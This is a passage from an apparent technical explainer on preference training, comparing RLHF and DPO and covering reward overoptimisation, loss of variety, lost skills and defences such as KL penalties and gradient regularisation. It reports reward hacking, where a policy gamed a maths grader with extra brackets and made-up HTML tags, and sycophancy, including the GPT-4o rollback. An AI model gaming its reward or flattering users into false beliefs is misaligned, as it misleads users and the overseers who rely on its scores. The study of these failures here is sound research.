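| Best policy for RLHF | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.562 | 0.59 |
| Policy that favours C | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.562 | −1.36 |

The last two policies are equally good for DPO, but the last one is far worse than the reference model for RLHF.

RLHF has a single optimum here only because the reward model scores C, and no label mentions C, so that score is a guess. If the reward model wrongly scored C at 3, the best policy would produce C 72% of the time. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) makes a similar point about an earlier comparison in which PPO's reward model also overrated unseen responses. It suggests that PPO did better because its penalty kept the policy close to the reference model.

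The same paper disputes a counterexample in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), where a policy minimises the DPO loss while giving 90% of its probability to a response that the reference model never produces. It argues that DPO training cannot reach that policy because a response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero. This objection does not apply to the example above, where C starts at 0.2, and it matters little in practice because a softmax gives every possible response some probability.

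Training would not necessarily drift towards C. If each response had its own logit, DPO would move only the logits of A and B and stop at probabilities of about 0.62 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.18 for C. In a network with shared weights, training can end at different probabilities. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) trained a small recurrent network on a single preference and found that both DPO and IPO extrapolated wrongly to unseen responses. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the two responses in each pair gradually fell as a language model was trained with DPO. The squeezing effect may help explain this form of likelihood displacement.

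### A disputed condition for equivalence

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the two methods are equivalent only if π* gives each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail because the log-odds of y⁺ against y⁻ under π* are the reference model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. If the reference model makes y⁻ ten times as likely as y⁺, its log-odds are −2.30. With β = 1 and a reward gap of 1.10, the log-odds under π* are −2.30 + 1.10 = −1.20, so the rejected response is still more than three times as likely as the preferred one.

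Their counterexample starts from π* and shifts some probability from y⁻ to y⁺. This lowers the DPO loss, so π* cannot be DPO's optimum. In the case above, raising the log-odds by 0.5 lowers the loss from 0.288 to 0.184.

But this calculation assumes that every label favours y⁺, whereas a reward gap of 1.10 means that 25% of labels should favour y⁻. With those labels included, the same shift raises the average loss from 0.562 to 0.584, and π* is the optimum. If every label does favour y⁺, the counterexample holds even when π* ranks the pair correctly, because the loss depends only on how far the log-odds have moved from the reference model's. The equivalence therefore fails because the labels are one-sided, not because of how π* ranks the pair. One-sided labels are common, since many datasets have only one label per pair, but a reward model trained on the same labels would also have no finite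 optimum.

Yang and colleagues estimate that π* would favour the rejected response in 45.5% of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1. This figure depends heavily on the units of the reward. The reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.20, so the average gap was 0.02. If the reward were a Bradley-Terry score, labellers would prefer the better response 50.5% of the time at that gap. The researchers acknowledge that RLHF's optimum also favours the rejected response in these pairs, so the figure is not evidence that RLHF would rank them better.

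They show that DPO can perform poorly when it starts from a bad model. After they trained the reference model on rejected responses, DPO reached length-corrected win rates of 15% to 17%. Their own variant, which requires a larger margin on pairs that are unlikely under the reference model, reached 24% to 28%. They did not run RLHF in this test.

### What fresh samples add

The DPO gradient is exactly zero at the policy that gives C 96% of the time. RLHF would sample C repeatedly from this policy, and the KL penalty would lower C's reward because C is nearly five times as likely as under the reference model. By the policy-gradient formula, the expected changes in the logits are proportional to 0.15 for A, 0.05 for B and −0.20 for C. RLHF therefore moves the policy back towards the reference model, even though no one has compared C with another response.

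Fresh samples also expose mistakes that appear only during training. If the policy starts adding a false claim to its answers, a fixed dataset may contain no example of it, but new samples will, and a good reward model can give them lower scores.

However, the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses change. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that if the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, training it on even unlimited labels for the SFT model's responses won't give the best fit on the policy's new responses.

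Collecting new labels would solve this but is expensive. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain the reward model on the old pairs, weighting each pair by how much more likely the policy has become to write its two responses. If each response is now twice as likely as under the SFT model, the pair counts four times as much. They report that this method outperforms PPO and DPO on summarisation and chat.

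### Iterative and online DPO

DPO can also use fresh samples. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, describe the usual procedure for iterative DPO:

1. Train a reward model on the existing pairs.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy and score them.
3. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, and train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss.
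4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new prompts and the updated policy.

A typical run has a few long rounds. Online DPO draws new samples before every weight update, and semi-online DPO draws them every few updates.

Developers also have to decide whether to keep the original reference model. In the version that Kim and colleagues describe, the latest policy becomes the new reference model in each round. If every round reached its exact solution for the same reward, the policy after T rounds would be

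π_T(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(T r(x, y)/β)

Resetting the reference model between rounds weakens the pull back to the original model, even though β stays the same. Three rounds with β = 0.1 would have the same effect as one round with β = 0.033.

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) use the same update rule in *REBEL*, but fit the log-ratio gap to the actual difference in rewards with a squared loss. They prove that a policy that fits these differences well in every round can compete with any policy whose responses the collected data cover. In their summarisation experiments with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, REBEL outperformed both PPO and DPO.

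### How much fresh samples help

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often DPO takes new samples and compared the results with GRPO. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A reward model scored the chat responses, and a program checked the maths answers. Some of the results, with GPT-4o as the judge for chat:

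| Method | AlpacaEval (chat, length-corrected) | Arena-Hard (chat) | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, new samples every 100 updates | – | – | 58.9 |
| DPO, new samples every 10 updates | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| DPO, new samples every 5 updates | 58.5 | 49.8 | – |
| Online DPO | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 59.1 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

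Online DPO beat offline DPO by 23 points on AlpacaEval, 12 on Arena-Hard and 5 on Math500. The offline pairs came from the starting model and had the same kind of scores, so the gap reflects the age of the samples more than their source or labels. For maths, sampling every 100 updates worked as well as sampling before every update, but for chat, sampling that rarely was too unstable. The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered much less than the age of the samples.

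These results come from one starting model. During chat training, responses became longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. Online DPO on chat prompts improved chat performance but lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and maths together avoided this loss.

A newer experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the reward model is partly responsible for the improvement. They relabelled a public dialogue dataset using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as a substitute for human judgement, then trained Pythia-2.8B on the new labels. They averaged the win rates against the base model and against the dataset's preferred responses. Offline DPO reached 63.3%. Iterative DPO reached 41.2% after its first round, which used a third of the prompts, and 72.7% after its third, with nearly three times the training time.

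The improvement is puzzling because iterative DPO's own reward model learned only from the pairs that offline DPO used, so it had no extra information about preferences. Zhang and colleagues found that this reward model made better use of those pairs. It estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, and was better at picking the best and worst of several new responses. They also found that the implicit reward could memorise randomly flipped labels, while a reward model built on the same network could not.

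They then used the reward model's preference estimates in DPO without sampling new responses. Their method, DP3O, replaces each label with a target t, a mix of the label and the reward model's estimate of the preference probability. The weight on the two pushes becomes β(t − σ(m)) instead of β(1 − σ(m)). With t = 0.75, the pushes stop at a margin of 1.10 and reverse beyond it. DP3O reached 68.0%, closing about half the gap between offline and iterative DPO. In this experiment, better preference estimates may therefore account for about half of iterative DPO's advantage, and fresh samples and other differences between the methods for the rest.

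The advantage disappears when the reward model is poor. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with some of the labels flipped:

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

Fresh samples do not always help. With 45% of labels flipped, iterative DPO made the model much worse than it was before training, because each round trained on new pairs that the reward model had ranked badly. *CroCo* (2026) tunes models on their own responses across languages. Its offline DPO gained about 0.6 over the baseline, while online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and varied more. *CroCo* attributes this small difference to the reward model's biases, which an online policy can keep learning to exploit.

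### Which side of the pair matters more

With fresh samples, the preferred response largely determines the direction of training. Suppose both responses in a pair are independent draws from the current policy, which is also the reference model. Every margin is zero, so the average push on the weights is proportional to

(β/2) E[∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x)]

Averaged over a policy's own samples, ∇log π is zero. The averages for the preferred and rejected responses must therefore be equal and opposite, and the expression simplifies to

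β E[∇log π(y⁺ | x)]

On average, this online DPO update is an SFT step on the preferred responses, and *CroCo* cites a proof of this by Pan and colleagues (2025). The rejected response still matters, because comparing the two responses determines which one is preferred, and subtracting the rejected response's gradient should reduce noise much as a baseline does.

The cancellation fails for a fixed dataset, where the responses no longer come from the current policy. Kim and colleagues show that, if responses do not influence one another, a response gains probability when it wins more of its comparisons than the policy's implicit rewards predict. The change is also proportional to how often the response appears in the data, so good responses gain more probability when they appear more often. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that if an excellent response appears in no pair,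 DPO has no direct signal to make it more likely, however low the loss becomes.

A high-quality preferred response may not help if it is too different from what the policy writes. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) examined 200 responses that GPT-4V had substantially revised. Ordinary DPO barely changed their average log-probability per token. This average rose significantly only when the researchers brought the model closer to the revised responses before running DPO.

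The difference between the two responses in a pair can matter more when no excellent response is available. Olmo 3's developers got a useful signal by pairing mediocre responses with worse ones, and refusal experiments by Razin and colleagues showed that pairs of very similar responses can do harm. Once a pair has a clear contrast, adding more combinations may not help. For maths, Lanchantin and colleagues paired every correct solution with every incorrect one and found no substantial improvement over one random pair per prompt.

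### The case for a fixed dataset

Offline DPO is simple to run. Developers can inspect and filter the pairs before training, reuse them for several models, and repeat a run without generating new text. It also improved the starting model on every test in Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison, but online training improved the model more.

A fixed dataset can also make training more stable. Errors in its labels do not compound as the policy changes, which helps explain why offline DPO held up better than iterative DPO when nearly half the labels were wrong. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the policy's next-token distributions became much more concentrated in every maths run except the offline one. They caution that they might have missed this change in offline DPO because they measured it on responses from the starting model.

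A fixed dataset saves the most when each sample is slow or expensive to generate. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains research agents, whose attempts at a task can involve many steps. Its developers had the SFT model attempt each task several times beforehand, then paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst. This produced about 21,000 pairs, and DPO training needed no further interaction.

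DPO's preferred responses can also come from a stronger model, so the policy does not have to sample a good response before it can be trained on one. This helps most with skills the policy rarely shows, provided the stronger model's responses are close enough to the policy's own for DPO to make them more likely.

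## What goes wrong when training is pushed too far

A reward model is a proxy for human judgement. Its scores match people's judgements of most responses but are wrong for others. Training makes any high-scoring response more likely, even if the score is wrong. Beyond a certain point, the scores keep rising while the quality of the responses falls. This is called overoptimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

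We can see this in the exact solution to the RLHF objective. In the earlier example, a reward model scores A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2. We now add a fourth response, D, which the reference model produces only 0.1% of the time (it produces C 19.9% of the time). D is bad, with a true reward of −2, but the reward model scores it at 4.

| Policy | Probability of D | KL divergence | Average score | Average true reward |
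|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 1.9% | 0.36 | 1.40 | 1.28 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 18% | 1.52 | 2.17 | 1.09 |
| Best policy, β = 0.25 | 94% | 6.32 | 3.87 | −1.75 |

With β = 1, the error barely matters and training improves the policy, but with β = 0.25, the policy almost always produces D. Testing the reward model on the reference model's responses would probably not reveal the problem, because only one in a thousand of those responses is D.

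### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold-standard" model in place of humans. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model and scored the policy's responses with the gold model.

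They used PPO without a KL penalty, and also best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value when d is e times as large, at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Under the best-of-n formula, it returns to its starting value at four times the peak's KL divergence. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where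 its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different kinds of error. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average. This noise makes the gain in quality smaller than the gain in score, which affects a, but it never makes quality fall. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data, which affects b. For example, longer answers might be better at every length in the training data but not at greater lengths.

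Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and overoptimised less. For reinforcement learning, a stayed about the same across reward model sizes, while b fell smoothly as size increased. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

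KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

The gold model is also only a stand-in for people. It was built on GPT-3, like the models it trained, so they may have shared some errors that human judges would have noticed. The experiment also doesn't account for the possibility that human labels differ from what people want.

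### The same pattern without a reward model

DPO can overoptimise too, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compared DPO, IPO and SLiC on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts. SLiC's loss, max(0, 1 − m), gives no gradient once a pair's margin m reaches 1. The researchers tried seven values of β for each method and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

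As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, win rates rose and then fell. The 1B model began to get worse almost immediately. At 6.9B, runs with a weak pull towards the reference model often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO overoptimised less, and hardly at all at 6.9B. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as the formula.

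This is possible because DPO's implicit reward is part of the policy. Overrating a response in DPO means making it more probable, whereas in RLHF an error in the reward model affects the policy only after the policy samples the overrated response. The training data can't rule out such errors, because a set of 60,000 pairs constrains at most 60,000 differences between log-ratios. Many policies therefore have the same loss, including some that favour responses nobody has judged, as in the earlier example.

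It is hard to tell from the training statistics when training has gone too far. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had a clear relationship with the win rate. As the log-probability of the preferred responses fell, the win rate first improved and then declined, so some likelihood displacement occurred while the model was still improving.

### Longer responses

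Even a slight bias towards length can have a large effect. Suppose a reward model adds 0.001 to the score for every extra token. A response that is 100 tokens longer than an equally good one gets an extra 0.1, which raises its predicted chance of being preferred only from 50% to 52.5%. But with β = 0.05, the exact solution multiplies the longer response's odds by e², or about 7.4. For a response 300 tokens longer, the factor is about 400.

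Length inflated the results of RLHF in Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, as we saw earlier, and DPO has the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* measured how much of the variation in the implicit reward length alone could explain. Length explained much more in the 1B model than in the larger ones, and more when the policy stayed close to the reference model. The paper suggests that a model relies more on simple features, such as length, when it has limited capacity or little freedom to change.

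Researchers also tried a version of DPO with a length correction. It had higher length-adjusted win rates but still overoptimised, and it did worse than ordinary DPO at low KL divergence. Correcting for one feature that the policy can exploit leaves the others. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) addresses such features in the reward model instead. The researchers added training pairs in which the rejected response had been altered to show the unwanted feature, such as a particular style. This reduced the reward models' average miscalibration by 6.9%, but most of it remained.

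### Less variety and worse calibration

In the earlier example, 60% of people want a detailed answer and 40% a short one, which gives a score gap of 0.41. Starting from equal probabilities, the exact solution gives the detailed answer 60% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.1. With the lower β, the policy almost stops giving the short answer, even though the reward model's scores accurately reflect people's preferences.

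*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) blames the KL penalty, which is surprising because that penalty is supposed to keep the policy close to a more varied model. But the KL penalty does two jobs at once. It rewards the policy for spreading out its probability (entropy) and for choosing responses that the reference model finds likely. Both have the same weight, β, so developers who lower β to allow more learning also lower the reward for variety. The paper's method, Soft Preference Learning, gives them separate weights. If the weight on entropy is τ, the best policy becomes

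π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(β/τ) exp(r(x, y)/τ)

With τ = 1 and β = 0.1, the split in the example is 60 to 40 again. The researchers report more varied chat responses, and better results on hard maths problems when the model has several attempts.

Labellers' tastes can also reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people favour responses to which the base model already assigns high probability, even among equally correct ones. If this preference adds 0.1 × log π_ref to the reward and β = 0.1, the exact solution squares the reference probabilities and then normalises them. Three equally good responses with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% end up at 78%, 20% and 2%.

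Preference training is not always the main cause, however. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 responses per prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks. They measured how much the responses differed in meaning, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

| Version of Olmo 3 | Change from SFT | Change from DPO | Change from reinforcement learning | Variety left |
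|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

SFT for the Think version used reasoning written by only two teacher models, which left little variety for DPO to remove. DPO had a much larger effect on the Instruct version, whose SFT data came from more sources. Versions trained by reinforcement learning alone kept 93% of the base model's variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which SFT instead preserved variety and DPO reduced it, until 40% to 79% of questions in a truthfulness test got answers that all meant the same thing. The results probably differ because of the SFT data, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that SFT can make a model either less or more varied, depending on the model and dataset.

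Training removes some variety that users don't need. On short coding tasks, Karouzos and colleagues found that only 38% of the drop in variety remained when they looked at correct answers alone; the rest came from removing wrong ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop remained. In story writing, the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, so people who give the same prompt are more likely to get similar stories. Yet an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

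The same sharpening can damage calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 70%, and answers like it are correct 70% of the time. If the reward model scores that answer 0.2 higher than the alternative and β = 0.1, training raises its probability to 95%, though it is no more likely to be correct. Soft Preference Learning, which counteracts the sharpening, also improved calibration on common multiple-choice tests. This is some indirect evidence that sharpening harms calibration, but it does not establish how much preference training usually worsens it.

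### Lost skills

Preference training changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, and the reward doesn't measure performance on tasks outside the training prompts. If an update on chat responses lowers the probability of correct translations, the KL penalty is the only term in the loss that can counteract this, and its effect is indirect. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, for example, online DPO on chat prompts made the model worse at maths.

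InstructGPT's developers had a similar problem. After PPO, their models did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They added a term to the RLHF objective that keeps training the model on ordinary text v from the pretraining data:

J(π) + γ E_v[log π(v)]

Each update then also moves the weights toward making pretraining text more likely, and γ sets how strongly. Adding these gradients recovered much of the lost performance and worked better than increasing the KL penalty, but it did not restore performance on every test. It can protect only skills that help predict the pretraining text.

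Developers can also train on more varied prompts, as Lanchantin and colleagues did by training on chat and maths together. If labels for a new domain are not available, developers can use a model's judgements instead. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* found that methods based on such pseudo-labels substantially reduced the loss of performance in new domains, but made the outputs much less varied.

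A model can get worse even at the task it is being trained on. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, using a program to check the answers. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the easiest fifth of the problems rose from 87.0% to 87.9%, while accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. Both changes are small, but accuracy also fell on the middle three fifths.

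### Flattery

People sometimes prefer a response because it agrees with them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of human preference data in which responses that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. A reward model trained on such labels learns to favour agreement, and RLHF can then make the language model sycophantic, endorsing users' beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong.

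Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when this happens from the exact solution. Consider a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the probability that the reference model agrees with it. Training changes this probability by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the responses that agree, and m₀ is the same average over those that don't. Agreement therefore increases whenever m₁ is greater than m₀. If the reference model agrees 30% of the time and agreement always adds 0.2 to the reward, β = 0.1 raises the rate to 76%. If the model starts at only 1%, the rate rises to about 7%. A model that rarely gives in to the user at the start has less agreement to amplify.

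A reward model that scores corrections higher than agreement on average can still increase sycophancy. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 10% score 2, for an average of 0.2. If the reference model agrees half the time, training with β = 2 lowers the rate of agreement slightly, to 48%, but β = 0.5 raises it to 70%, because weighting responses by exp(reward/β) strongly favours the few with very high scores. Weak training (high β) may therefore look safe when stronger training (low β) with the same reward model would not be.

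In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that behaviour shifted in every configuration they considered. They also derived a penalty on agreement that is the smallest change to the reward that stops sycophancy from rising above its starting level. To apply it, developers need to recognise when a user's belief is false, which is easy for arithmetic but much harder for contested questions.

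### The GPT-4o rollback

After an OpenAI update in April 2025, GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) that night. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

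The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made things worse by favouring agreeable responses. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed "short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

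Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

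OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so we don't know how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The failure of the user trial is easier to explain, because the trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback used in the reward. If people give flattery a thumbs-up during training, they will probably do so in the trial as well, so an independent check needs to measure something that the reward does not.

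### The KL penalty and early stopping

The usual defence is the KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect as stopping training early. For a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, which only made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve. They warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

Ackermann and colleagues found a larger benefit. They trained Qwen2.5 models to follow instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano supplying the preferences for the reward model and judging the final responses. They stopped each run early based on its win rate during training and tuned the strength of each defence. These are the win rates against reference responses:

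| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| RLHF, no defence | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| RLHF, KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| RLHF, KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| RLHF, gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Since every run used early stopping, the KL penalty must have had an effect here beyond that of early stopping. The results may differ because Gao and colleagues used PPO, whose clipping already limits how fast the policy changes. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect.

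A KL penalty can also hold back useful learning. When the 0.5B model was trained on school maths problems, with a program checking the answers, it reached 52.1% accuracy without a penalty and 44.2% with one. The penalty applies to any departure from the reference model, whether it makes the responses better or worse.

Early stopping needs a measure of quality that the policy has not been trained to maximise. The reward model's score is unsuitable because it usually keeps rising even after quality starts to fall, and DPO's loss is no more reliable. Developers have to get people or a stronger model to judge samples from several checkpoints. This lets them choose the best checkpoint in a run, but it does not improve the best quality the run reaches.

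### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Gradient regularisation tries to steer the policy away from the reward model's mistakes without tying it to the reference model. It assumes that true quality changes gradually, so that two very similar responses should have similar scores. If one of them scores far higher than the other, at least one of the scores is probably wrong. Training should therefore favour policies for which the average reward J changes little when the weights change slightly. Ackermann and colleagues do this by maximising

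J − γ‖∇J‖²

The effect of the second term is estimated by computing the gradient, moving the weights a short distance along it, and computing the gradient again on the same sampled responses. In a maths run, this increased the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

Gradient regularisation had the highest win rate at all three sizes in the table. Its advantage was largest when the reward model was weak, but reference resets did slightly better with the strongest one. The most dramatic results came from maths training, where a small language model was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without a defence, the policy learned to get undeserved high scores by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The 1.5B model's real accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a defence, but rose to 55.5%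 with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with gradient regularisation.

Reference resets, which replace the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals, may work for a similar reason. On Reddit summaries, they raised the win rate of Pythia-1B from 62.2% to 78.1%, but they did not help Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the exact solution, repeated resets are equivalent to a smaller β, but no fixed β the researchers tried performed as well. The researchers found that when training continued after the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses.

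Gradient regularisation can fail when the reward model gives high scores to a whole region of similar bad responses. The reward is flat there, so the method could even lead the policy towards it. A general bias towards long answers might create such a region. Ackermann and colleagues did not see this happen, but their proof does not rule it out. The proof also assumes continuous actions, while a language model chooses among discrete tokens.

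### Ensembles and fresh labels

Averaging the scores of several reward models should help if the models make different mistakes, and using the lowest score is more cautious. Collecting new labels on the current policy's responses addresses the mistakes more directly. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested both approaches over four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses from the latest policy on 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a new reward model and ran PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million.

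After the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even past that point. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best, clearly better than using only the latest labels. Some overoptimisation remained with every method, and the gains levelled off after three rounds.

Averaging the scores of reward models from different rounds was not significantly better than using the latest model. Averaging their weights gave similar results and takes less compute, because only one model has to run. With 160-million-parameter reward models, using either the average or the lowest score gave substantially better results, close to those from pooling all the labels. An ensemble of weak models may not help much because the models share too many errors.

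Starting each round from the SFT model was the most reliable choice. When training instead continued from the previous policy, an overoptimised policy was hard to repair, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the old and new weights gave steady improvement but did not fix the worst runs.

Gao and colleagues made a more encouraging prediction than these results support. They assumed that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. Under these assumptions, splitting a run into k rounds would add b d log k to the gold score, so four rounds could reach four times the peak of a single round. In their calculation, each round continues from the previous round's policy, the approach that did worst in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. The assumptions probably fail when an earlier round has gone too far or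 left the policy with too little variety to learn from.

### When each model trains the other

Repeated retraining can also create a feedback loop, because the policy generates the responses used to train the next reward model. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that the usual procedure can reinforce the reward model's errors instead of correcting them, which they call alignment collapse. When the policy exploits an error, its responses dominate the new training data. A reward model with too little capacity may then fit this narrow set of responses in a way that preserves the error or creates new ones nearby.

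The standard policy gradient treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues derive the full gradient for a policy that also takes into account how its responses will change the next reward model. It has the same form as the ordinary policy gradient, but with an extra term in the reward. In a simplified version, this term is

−(r − U)‖∇r‖²

where U is the response's true value and the gradient is with respect to the reward model's weights. If the reward model overrates a response, r − U is positive and the term lowers its reward. The reduction is larger when retraining on that response would change its score a lot. If the reward model underrates a response, the term raises its reward.

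Developers don't know U, so the researchers also propose an estimate based on the last two versions of the reward model. If a response's score fell from 2.0 to 1.4 in the latest retraining, the older model had probably overrated it, and the correction is proportional to −0.6. This assumes the latest change is a good guide to the remaining error.

In a small simulation with a known true value, the ordinary method moved towards the best policy and then drifted away, while the corrected method reached it. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true value. A larger reward model could greatly reduce the problem without any correction.

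They then trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 rounds. In each round, the model generated eight responses, and training raised the probability of the one with the best score. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the version that used the true preferences beat ordinary training in 63.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. That version had an unfair advantage because it used the simulated human judge to choose responses, while ordinary training did not. The practical version, which used only the reward models, won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374, a win rate of 54.6% excluding ties.

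This is modest evidence for the correction, and weaker evidence that collapse is common in real training. The researchers trained only the reward model's last layer, and their simulation suggests that such limited capacity makes collapse more likely. Wolf and colleagues retrained their reward models on the labels from every round, and those models became more accurate over time instead. Keeping the old comparisons may prevent much of the problem, because the new reward model still has to rank responses that the policy no longer produces.

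## Getting preferred responses without changing the weights

Inference-time alignment leaves the weights unchanged and uses extra computation on each query. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, which samples n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. Other methods adjust the next-token probabilities during generation, or show the model criticism of its earlier attempts and ask it to try again. All of these methods need a measure of preference at query time, usually a reward model.

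### How best-of-n moves probability

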